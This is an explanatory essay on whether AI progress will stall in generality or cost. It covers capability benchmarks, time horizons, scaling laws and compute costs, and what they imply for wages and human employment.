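# Will AI progress hit a wall in generality or cost?

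## What would count as a wall in generality or in cost?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2020s. Some people expect it to keep improving until it can do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people can. Others expect it to stop short of that, at what researchers and journalists loosely call a wall. The wall might be one of generality, where AI remains unable to do some kinds of work, or one of cost, where AI could do the work but only for more money than the work is worth. Much of the disagreement comes from people using "wall" to mean several different things.

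### The basic terms

Every system discussed here is built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run sets the weights automatically, as the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes. The model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and when it makes a mistake, the training software adjusts the weights to improve its performance. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training makes the kind that scores well more likely. Developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars by early 2026.

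Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a task. A developer pays for a training run once, but somebody pays for inference at every use, so a task can be expensive to perform even if training a model to do it was affordable. Training and inference both use compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

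A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, which takes more compute at inference. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives high up before grinding and dry before drowning. A model without reasoning immediately answered that it was a sugar cube and justified each line poorly. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean. An agent is a model with tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, and software that lets it take many steps in a row, looking at the result of each attempt before trying again.

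### Measuring progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of marking the answers. Once the best models score close to full marks, the test can no longer distinguish between them, and scores level off because of the test's limits. In his annual survey, published in October, the investor Nathan Benaich found that benchmarks meant to challenge models for years were nearing their ceilings within months (Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*).

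The research group Epoch AI deals with this by combining 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope (how sharply scores rise as ability rises). The expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

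so that a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets half marks. A statistical fit finds all these numbers together, using the models that have results on several of the same tests. Old and new models can then share one scale even if no single test suits both. Epoch AI fixed the scale by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. The scale has no maximum. A wall would therefore show up as a flattening line and not as any particular score. The index does inherit one weakness from its ingredients: developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes it look more capable than it is.

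The time horizon measures something easier to picture, the length of task that an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. If *t* is the human time and *h* the 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

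chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%, and the gap can be large: the best systems that Bengio and colleagues describe had a 50% horizon of just over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes.

An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. It doesn't show that an agent can do any day-long job, because the tasks are mostly in software, come with clear instructions and can be marked by a program. The human times also come from people new to the project, who are slower than an employee who knows it. Equal multiples of the horizon can also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,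 Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. A steady run of doublings may hide periods when progress was easy and periods when it was hard.

### Two limits

A generality limit is a kind of economically valuable task that AI cannot learn to do to human standard at any realistic price. Bengio and colleagues list household work among the things that AI could not usefully do in early 2026. That makes it a candidate for a limit, and it would become one if robots still tidied a stranger's kitchen less well than an ordinary cleaner after developers had tried everything they could reasonably pay for. Robots are showing signs of progress. Benaich reports that a robot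 model from Skild, shown unfamiliar tasks on video, scored 66% on the company's own measure of success, against 9% for a model that had the same training data and compute but took its instructions in words.

AI hits a cost limit when it could do or learn a task, but only for more than the task is worth or a person would charge. In an invented example, a bookkeeper charges $60 to put a small shop's monthly receipts in order. An agent can do it for $20 an attempt, but checking each attempt takes $10 of someone's time, and only one in three is acceptable. The average cost per completed task is ($20 + $10) ÷ ⅓, or $90, so the shop keeps its bookkeeper. This calculation understates the agent's likely cost because it assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. An agent may fail some tasks every time, and then paying for more attempts doesn't help. METR found that on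 tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Four things called a wall

In the strictest sense, a wall is a fixed ceiling on ability, a point past which more compute, more data and better methods all add nothing. Some such ceilings certainly exist, since nobody can play noughts and crosses better than perfectly. They matter for human work only if they lie below what people can do, in which case they are generality limits.

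Diminishing returns are much milder than a wall. Each further unit of input brings a smaller gain than the last, but the gains continue. If every tenfold increase in training spending adds the same amount of ability, going from $10 million to $100 million costs an extra $90 million, and the next equal step costs an extra $900 million. Ability would still rise at a steady rate if budgets grew tenfold on a regular schedule. Diminishing returns become a cost limit only when the next step costs more than anybody expects to earn from it. They are also not inevitable at every stage. METR's study of research at Anthropic in November 2026 found no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress there from speeding up further, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI).

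A plateau below human level on some tasks is harder to see, because a rising average can hide it. A model may improve at mathematics and programming, and so score higher on the ECI, without improving at work that requires taste or judgement. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged" ability. Establishing a plateau would take several generations of models that improve elsewhere but not on the task in question, so one poor result is not enough. If the plateau also persisted when methods changed, it would be a generality limit confined to that kind of work.

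Finally, people speak of a wall when the ability exists but is too expensive to use. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes AI researchers running up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. That may be good value for a laboratory racing its competitors, but it would make no sense for a firm that wants its invoices sorted. This is the clearest case of a cost limit, and the least permanent of the four walls, because lower prices would remove it without any gain in ability.

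### Limits and chosen slowdowns

Progress can also slow because people decide to slow it. A legislature might forbid training runs above a certain size, investors might put their money elsewhere, or laboratories might agree to hold back. By late 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, might be key to coordinating a slowdown. But Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, even as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued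 for slowing down, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026).

One way to tell a limit from a chosen slowdown is to ask whether progress would resume if people changed their minds. If a law or agreement caused the slowdown, progress would resume once it ended, but a generality limit would remain. A loss of investment is harder to classify. If investors leave because of a general stock market panic, their leaving is no evidence about what AI can do. If they leave because each new model costs far more than the last and earns only slightly more, their decision reflects a cost limit. Electricity is also a mixed case, since both engineering and planning law determine how fast anyone can build power stations.

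### Where AI stood in late 2026

By the end of 2026 the strongest models worked at or near expert level on a wide range of computer tasks. In November Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. METR's update that month, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks to its test. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information in reporting that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked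 Anthropic's newest public model to turn a tiny keyboard into a games console, and it wrote six working games without instructions for the device. It also rebuilt a very hard 1941 literature course as a website, with no major errors that Mollick could find. The first version was joyless, however, and the model did not detect this. Judgement was a common weakness. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the agents in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) finished just under half of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

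Opinions about what comes next fall roughly into three camps. Laboratory leaders tend to see no wall. Altman said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning a period of runaway progress, and in December he promised models smarter than anything humanity knows of, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) disputes his July claim. Some researchers think that present training methods will level off. Bengio and colleagues record both this view and the opposite one, with little consensus between them. Others, including Naam (2026), expect progress to continue but well below the trend lines. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated that at 80% success the task lengths implied by benchmarks were 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own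 work and 41 times Google's.

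## Does human work survive only if AI stalls on generality or cost?

In two centuries of automation, machines have taken over many tasks but have always left others for people. The worry is that AI might leave none. Suppose AI can do every paid task as well as a person, including manual tasks and tasks nobody has invented yet, and does each for less than a person needs to live on. Then no employer gains by paying anyone a living wage. So if people still earn their living by working in the distant future, it seems that AI must have run into a generality limit or a cost limit.

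*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a survey for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a shorter-range version, popular with some technology executives, in which AI masters most white-collar tasks within about a decade, employers lay people off, and too few new jobs appear. That version could be wrong simply because its timing is wrong. The long-run version is harder to rebut, because in it AI also does whatever new jobs appear. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues for the long-run version at length, defining AGI (artificial general intelligence) as technology that can replace human workers in all tasks. Its author, Matthew Barnett, guessed in January 2025 that wages had a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below the minimum needed for survival within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. His forecast covers only wages, and people might still live well on dividends, state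 benefits or charity.

The answer depends largely on what "human work survives" means. It could mean only that some work exists, which is a very weak claim, since a person willing to take a dollar a day can nearly always find something to do. It could also mean that work pays a living wage, or that most people work, and pay and employment can move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* compares two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over during roughly the past 40 years. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment rose by 175%. Software had removed the simple parts of the accounting job, so fewer people were skilled enough to do what remained. It had removed the difficult parts of the inventory job, so many more people could do the rest.

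### Comparative advantage

Economists usually dispute the step from "AI is better and cheaper" to "nobody hires people" by appealing to comparative advantage, an idea David Ricardo applied to trade between countries about 200 years ago. Two parties produce more together if each does the work for which it gives up the least other output, even when one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI chip rents for $2 an hour. Looking after a frail person for an hour takes a robot ten chip-hours, while an hour's worth of bookkeeping takes an AI agent one. The machines do both jobs at least as well as people. A person who spends an hour on care frees $20 worth of chip time for other uses, compared with $2 for an hour of bookkeeping. People should therefore do the caring, and a care home gains by hiring them at any wage below $20 an hour. This holds only while chips are scarce, because freeing a chip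 is worth nothing if others sit idle.

The same calculation puts a ceiling on pay. If an hour of someone's work takes AI *k* chip-hours at $2 each, no employer will pay more than 2*k* dollars for it. The ceiling is $40 an hour at *k* = 20, $20 at *k* = 10, $10 at *k* = 5, and 20 cents at *k* = 0.1. Someone who needs $15 an hour to live can't earn it once *k* drops below 7.5. Comparative advantage still holds, because there is always some job in which the person is least outclassed, but that job eventually pays too little to live on. Epoch AI's essay makes a similar reply to the economists, arguing that the principle shows that both sides gain from trade but not whether the gain will buy enough food.

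But chip prices also change. In a June 2026 interview with two economists, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that an H100, an Nvidia chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. Smarter models make each chip-hour more valuable. If *k* halves while the rent doubles, the ceiling on pay stays the same, so the calculation has to include the whole economy.

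### What a skill is worth when AI can copy it

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, does this. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute and that the supply of compute grows without limit. In the long run the wage for a skill that competes with AI is then

wage = *A* × CEU

where *A* is the value of what one more unit of compute produces. CEU stands for "compute-equivalent units", the compute that AI needs to replace an hour of that skill at the most compute-hungry task the worker can do. In the example above, *A* is $2 and the CEU of somebody who can both care and keep books is 10.

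Restrepo finds that AI enters all bottleneck work, meaning work that has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, such as producing food and energy. A reader of Ricardo might instead expect people and AI to split the work, each keeping some of it entirely. But if only people farmed, AI would multiply everything else while the harvest stayed the same, and the price of food would climb until somebody put compute to work on farms. People may go on farming, but not without AI farming too. Only supplementary work, which the economy can grow without, can remain wholly human. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality and customer support. Fortune (2026) reported the finding as most human work not being important enough to automate. This is less comforting than it sounds, because in the model this work stays human when so many people are available to do it that their pay, which is below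 *A* × CEU, is too low to justify using compute instead.

Labour's share, the part of national income that goes to wages, is roughly 60% in rich economies today. In Restrepo's model it cannot exceed

*H* / (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is all the compute in the economy and *H* is the compute that it would take to replace all the workers. When *Q* equals *H*, labour gets at most half, and when *Q* is 99 times *H*, at most 1%. Wages need not fall while this happens. If an economy grows tenfold and labour's share drops from 60% to 6%, the total wage bill is the same as before and the owners of compute have taken all the growth.

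Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain, and 10^54 for all the computers that might exist in the long run. Ten billion brains would total 10^26 to 10^28, a tiny fraction of that long-run figure. But *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI compute in 2025 at about 10^22 operations a second, well below the total for human brains. These comparisons are crude, because a machine may need far less calculation than a brain for the same task, as a pocket calculator does for long division.

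Restrepo also proves that average wages end up no lower than they were before AI existed. If a representative group of workers moved to a region without AI and worked in the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. If their pay in the AI economy were lower than the value of that output, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so their pay cannot be lower.

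The effect of a fall in *k* therefore depends on whether it falls for one task or for all of them. If better methods halve *k* for bookkeeping alone, the value of a chip-hour hardly changes, so the ceiling on a bookkeeper's pay halves. If *k* halves for every task at once, each chip-hour produces twice as much and is worth twice as many goods, so a wage at the ceiling still buys as much as before. The carer may earn $10 instead of $20, but food and medicine cost half as much. Anyone who expects the price of AI work to fall below the cost of living is assuming that the cost of living won't fall too.

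The two effects cancel only if nothing is scarce except compute and human skill. The region without AI needs farmland, and in the real world data centres and robot factories would compete for the same land and energy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, mention rare earth minerals as another such input and call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They add that Restrepo compares full automation with none. Moving from today's partial automation to full automation could still leave workers worse off.

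Epoch AI's essay rests its pessimism on these other scarce inputs. Take an economy in which

output = *T* × labour^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1

where *T* is the level of technology, the exponents are invented, and AI workers count as labour. If AI multiplies labour 100-fold and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 84%. If capital (factories, roads, machines) also grows 100-fold, the wage falls by 37%, entirely because there is no more land than before. A 58% improvement in technology would undo that. Barnett thinks that technology could well outrun the squeeze for many years, even after AGI arrives, but not for ever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Restrepo answers that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents taken together would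 rise in any case. That is good news for landowners. A tenant could still lose.

How wages change during the transition depends on what holds automation back. If compute is the constraint, Restrepo expects workers to shift gradually out of each task as machines take it on. If methods are the constraint, wages change unevenly. Workers whose skill AI cannot yet copy may earn a large premium because their work is a bottleneck for everything else, and they lose that premium suddenly when the last of their tasks is automated.

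### The parts of a job that AI can't do yet

Much of today's optimism about human work concerns bottlenecks inside jobs. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives an example in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a keynote that builds on an essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes answering for it afterwards. AI is reducing the time spent on coding, which was perhaps a third of the work. If coding took no time, each engineer would finish 50% more projects, so a 50% rise in demand for software would keep every engineer busy.

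But deciding and delivering are tasks too, and AI may learn them. Autor and Thompson recall that human-computer teams once beat the best computers at chess, but rapid progress in AI soon made the teams obsolete. If people keep the remaining part of a job only because AI never learns it or stays too expensive to use, the original claim stands. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* examines the case where AI stays too expensive. Seeing, moving and handling things come easily to people but can take a machine enormous amounts of calculation. People then keep the physical bottleneck tasks for a long time, or for good if compute stops growing, and labour's share of income stays above zero. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also rank tasks by the compute a machine needs for them. In their model, wages stay high until automation passes a threshold, so long as labour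 remains scarce relative to capital.

Narayanan has a better argument. He expects that reorganising work around AI will take decades, so no laboratory breakthrough will put everyone out of work. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric ones. The gains came after about 40 years, once they had rebuilt the factory around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired people. Other evidence also suggests that automation is slow. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of jobs that computer vision can already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Telephone operators lost their work gradually from 1920 to 1940, although the technology to replace them already existed.

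So human work could outlast the careers of everyone now employed even if AI hit no limit in generality or cost. The claim that human work survives only if AI hits such a limit needs the qualifier "in the long run", and it isn't obvious how long that is. Unlike electric motors, AI agents may do some of the reorganising themselves, which could shorten the delay.

### Buyers who want a person

Some customers pay for a human being's involvement, which AI can't provide however much it improves. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement spectators come to see. Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, one of Patel's two guests, calls all goods and services in which a person's involvement is part of the value the "relational sector". It includes parts of ordinary jobs. A machine might do all of a doctor's paperwork and most of the diagnosis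 while patients still pay extra to hear the result from a person. Imas's essay *What will be scarce?* (MIT FutureTech, 2026) opens with Starbucks, which automated more and more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas for each shop.

Imas has tested the idea in experiments. In one, people offered real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they offered much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, offers for the human-made print dropped a lot, but offers for the AI print did not change. Fortune (2026) described related work in which people were willing to pay about twice as much for an identical product after learning that a random group of others could not buy it. That premium was greatly reduced when AI was involved in making the product.

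An art print is about as favourable a case for human work as anyone could choose, whereas few people care who processes their insurance claim. Imas says nobody has the data to tell which jobs are relational. Even where people do prefer human work, that preference has limits. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a vastly better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch.

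The other guest, Phil Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, doubts that people will spend most of their money on each other. A Mongolian economist long ago, told that machines would one day make everything, might have predicted that people would soon have all the yurts and yogurt they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented a vast range of other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Trammell expects this to happen again, though he thinks it could go either way.

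But a small share of spending might be enough. In the tenfold larger economy described above, 6% of spending would cover today's entire wage bill. Whether that would support most people depends on how widely the money is spread, since a few hundred stars could take nearly all of it. The result with 500 copies is mildly encouraging, because if buyers pay for a connection with one particular person, each worker can serve only a limited number of buyers.

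### Rules that require a person

Law and morality can also keep people in work. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, models an economy that has more compute than it can use but still needs a human act, such as a judgement or a signature, for every unit of output. In this economy everyone works and all the income goes to labour, but pay becomes more equal because deep knowledge adds little when AI is free. Garicano's real-world example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and within about a year a model was outperforming radiologists on some tests. Demand for radiologists and their pay later reached record highs. Real scans vary more than test scans, and a doctor remains legally responsible for each one.

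How much work a rule protects depends on its details. A law that lets one doctor sign off on a thousand machine-read scans a day saves very few jobs. The reason people want the rule also matters. If they want a human judge because they think humans decide better, that reason disappears once machines decide better. If they believe that a person accused of a crime has a right to answer to another person, no progress in AI weakens that reason, and the work stays human even if AI has no limit on generality or cost. This is an exception to the original claim, but a court that needs a human judge may not need human clerks.

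Narayanan would extend such rules much further. He thinks a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be catastrophic for dignity and democracy, even if the systems behaved well. He wants policy to prevent it, in which case human work would survive by political choice.

Tastes and rules might keep some people employed, but it is unclear how many. The economist Daniel Susskind, whom Tawil quotes, warns that there may not be enough demand to employ everyone who wants work.

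### New kinds of work

About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940, according to Autor and Thompson. They cite this figure in the first of two scenarios, in which AI creates valuable human expertise that nobody can now imagine. In the second, labour loses all scarcity value. Beachfront houses and social status would still be scarce, but most people would have nothing to sell. They are highly confident that most adults will be working in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050.

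The historical record can't settle which scenario is right. New specialties employed people because the machines of the day could not do them. An AI that could learn any task could learn a new one as soon as it appeared. New tasks may also be too few to make up for the jobs lost. In Tawil's example, a shop replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one attendant, which creates a new job but leaves three people out of work.

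Garicano offers a more careful reason for hope, which holds even if AI can do the new tasks. Somebody has to turn a messy need into a job that AI can attempt, by specifying it, supplying the data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for. Call the cost of this work *C* and the expected value of AI's output on the task *z*. If a task is worth $100 when done correctly and AI succeeds 80% of the time, *z* is $80. If *C* is $30, entrepreneurs profit by creating such tasks, and they continue until every chip is in use. Competition then bids the price of the compute for each task up to *z* − *C*, or $50. Because compute has a price, human time that saves compute is worth paying for.

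If *C* is $80 or more, nobody creates new tasks, chips sit idle and earn nothing, and everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. In this model, machines replace people as they replaced horses only if three conditions hold at once: AI works without human help, compute exceeds the tasks available, and new tasks cost too much to set up.

The result guarantees only that the wage is above zero, so it could still be far below a living wage. It also assumes that each solved problem is worth the same no matter how many others people have already solved, but entrepreneurs would probably take the best opportunities first. If the next task is worth only $40, *z* is $32. With *C* still at $30, the compute earns $2, and human time loses most of its value too.

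### What job figures from 2026 can test

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees through ADP payroll records. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. They find no widespread job loss, but employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations while rising by about 10% in the other three. The study reports this as a 19% gap (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and base pay has hardly responded. The declines are concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

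Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. According to SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the US and the UK, but those falls began in 2022, which is early for AI to be the main cause.

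Even perfect figures would not test the claim about limits, because it concerns what happens if AI can do everything for less than people can live on. In 2026 AI could not yet do ordinary housework. People who expect AI to hit a limit and people who expect no limit both predict that most adults would still have jobs at this stage. Fewer openings for young programmers would not settle their disagreement either, since AI can take over part of one occupation and then stall.

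A fair test would need an occupation in which AI does the whole job, costs less than a person can live on, and serves customers who don't care who does the work. Translation comes closest. Narayanan says that AI was almost as good as human translators nearly a decade ago and that the number of translators has stayed roughly stable, partly because there is always more to translate. This counts against the idea that jobs vanish as soon as machines match people. But it doesn't show whether translators' pay has held up, and the inventory clerks' pay fell even though they kept their jobs.

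### The version of the claim that survives

Some human work would survive even if AI had no limits, though it might pay very little. If "survives" means that most people earn a living from work, a narrower version of the claim holds. Suppose AI can do all the work, including work not yet invented, in which neither customers nor the law care who does it. Suppose also that competition for land, energy and other scarce inputs has pushed the value of an hour's labour below what a person needs to live on. Then, once firms have had time to reorganise, most people can live by working only if spending on human company and skill for their own sake is large and widely spread, or if laws keep people in jobs.

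Anyone who expects mass employment at good wages without relying on customers' tastes or legislation is therefore counting on AI hitting a limit in generality or cost. Even without any weakness in AI, a cost limit could arise if people keep finding so many valuable uses for compute that hiring a person stays cheaper than using AI for much ordinary work.

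## Does each gain in capability cost more compute than the last?

If capability means skill at predicting text, the answer is yes. Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and can measure its error. The error falls as compute rises, but each equal reduction takes more compute than the one before. It is much less clear whether the same is true of abilities people would pay for.

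### How a scaling law works

Researchers call the error the loss. They calculate it by taking minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a sample of text, then averaging the results. A perfect score would be zero, but no model can reach it because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can reliably finish "my sister's name is".

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

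loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. The fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4 and *B* = 410.7. *E* is the irreducible error, which would remain even for an ideal predictor. The second and third terms make up the reducible error. The second comes from the model's limited size, and the third from the limited amount of text it trains on.

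Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a large model trained on little text and a smaller model trained on more. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its successor, Chinchilla, used roughly the same compute to train 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens. The loss formula gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993 for Gopher and 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla also did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher.

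### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) proposed an earlier law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with as few as 768 weights and as many as 1.5 billion, and found that loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.05, provided the developer used the compute optimally. Their formula had no term for irreducible loss, though they knew the trend had to level off eventually. They estimated that it would break down by 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there. GPT-4 later used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and models have kept improving since.

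The two laws imply different ways to use extra compute. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion weights, found that size and text should each grow by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed much of the disagreement to how quickly the adjustments to the weights shrink during training. Kaplan's 2020 experiments shrank them on the same schedule however much text a model saw. This made short runs look worse than they needed to be, and so made extra text look less valuable. Most of the 2020 models were also very small.

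So a trend that held across seven orders of magnitude was still a poor guide to the next few. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found a similar weakness in the 2022 formula, which fits the original data well but predicts less accurately the further it is extrapolated to larger training runs.

### What it costs to halve the error

Suppose the reducible error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, the exponent from 2020. Halving the error then takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Each further reduction of the same size requires a much larger multiple of compute. Going from an error of 4 to 3 takes 315 times as much, from 3 to 2 about 3,300 times, and from 2 to 1 about a million times. If training compute grows fivefold every year, though, a millionfold increase takes a little under nine years.

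Halving the error takes less compute under the 2022 law. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), when model size and training text grow together, reducible error falls roughly as compute to the power 0.15, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that takes under three years. Part of the difference arises because the 2020 law has no floor, so its exponent describes the whole loss, while the 2022 law's exponent describes only the reducible part. Under the 2022 law, 1.69 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 is irreducible, so the total could never halve, though the remaining 0.25 could.

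The philosopher Toby Ord makes the pessimistic case in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Ord points out that in most of life, people would expect 70 times the resources to bring an improvement, and needing such an increase again and again would be a sign that things were going badly. He calls this "poor but predictable scaling". He also argues that the 2022 results make matters worse, because the loss bends away from a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. That argument is weaker, since a fixed floor on the loss would bend the line even if the reducible error followed a perfect power law.

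Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, concludes that chips and methods must keep getting more efficient for the next step to stay affordable. Ord concedes that revenue and real-world impact may grow much faster than technical quality, perhaps even faster than costs.

### From error to usefulness

That concession matters because the link between error and usefulness is the weak point in both sides' arguments. Optimists expect ability to keep rising because loss has fallen predictably for years, while pessimists expect it to stall because loss falls ever more slowly. Both assume they know how much more useful a model becomes when its loss falls by a given amount, but nobody has a reliable law for that. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth changes in loss might hide jumps in ability, much as smooth economic growth hides the particular inventions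 behind it.

In controlled experiments, a model's loss closely predicts its test scores. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) trained small models, with 14 million to 600 million weights, on text that was either repeated or paraphrased. On every benchmark, a single curve related loss to score for all the models, whatever their size or training. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), from Apple, predicted benchmark accuracy directly from training compute with a simple power law, as long as the ratio of training text to weights stayed fixed.

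Outside such experiments, loss predicts task scores less reliably. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews attempts to forecast task scores from loss and describes them as unreliable under realistic conditions. One reason is that most tests score only the model's top choice. A model that raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 40% may still get no credit, and then get full credit after a small further increase.

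Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied about 7,000 downloadable models. For each level of training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. Among models that had completed only the first stage of training, those with more compute often scored lower than those with less. Among models that had been refined after that stage, the best scores rose steadily with compute along an S-shaped curve. On four of six tests, a curve fitted to one period's models also fit the next period's to within two percentage points. On hard mathematics problems, the curve kept rising from one period to the next. The best models with 13 billion weights could score about 3% on those problems at the start of the data and 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they went from 15% to 52%, a difference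 in progress that a single formula for loss could not have predicted.

Usefulness can also grow faster than accuracy because long tasks have many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, suppose that a model gets each step right with probability *p* and that one mistake ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is then

steps = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

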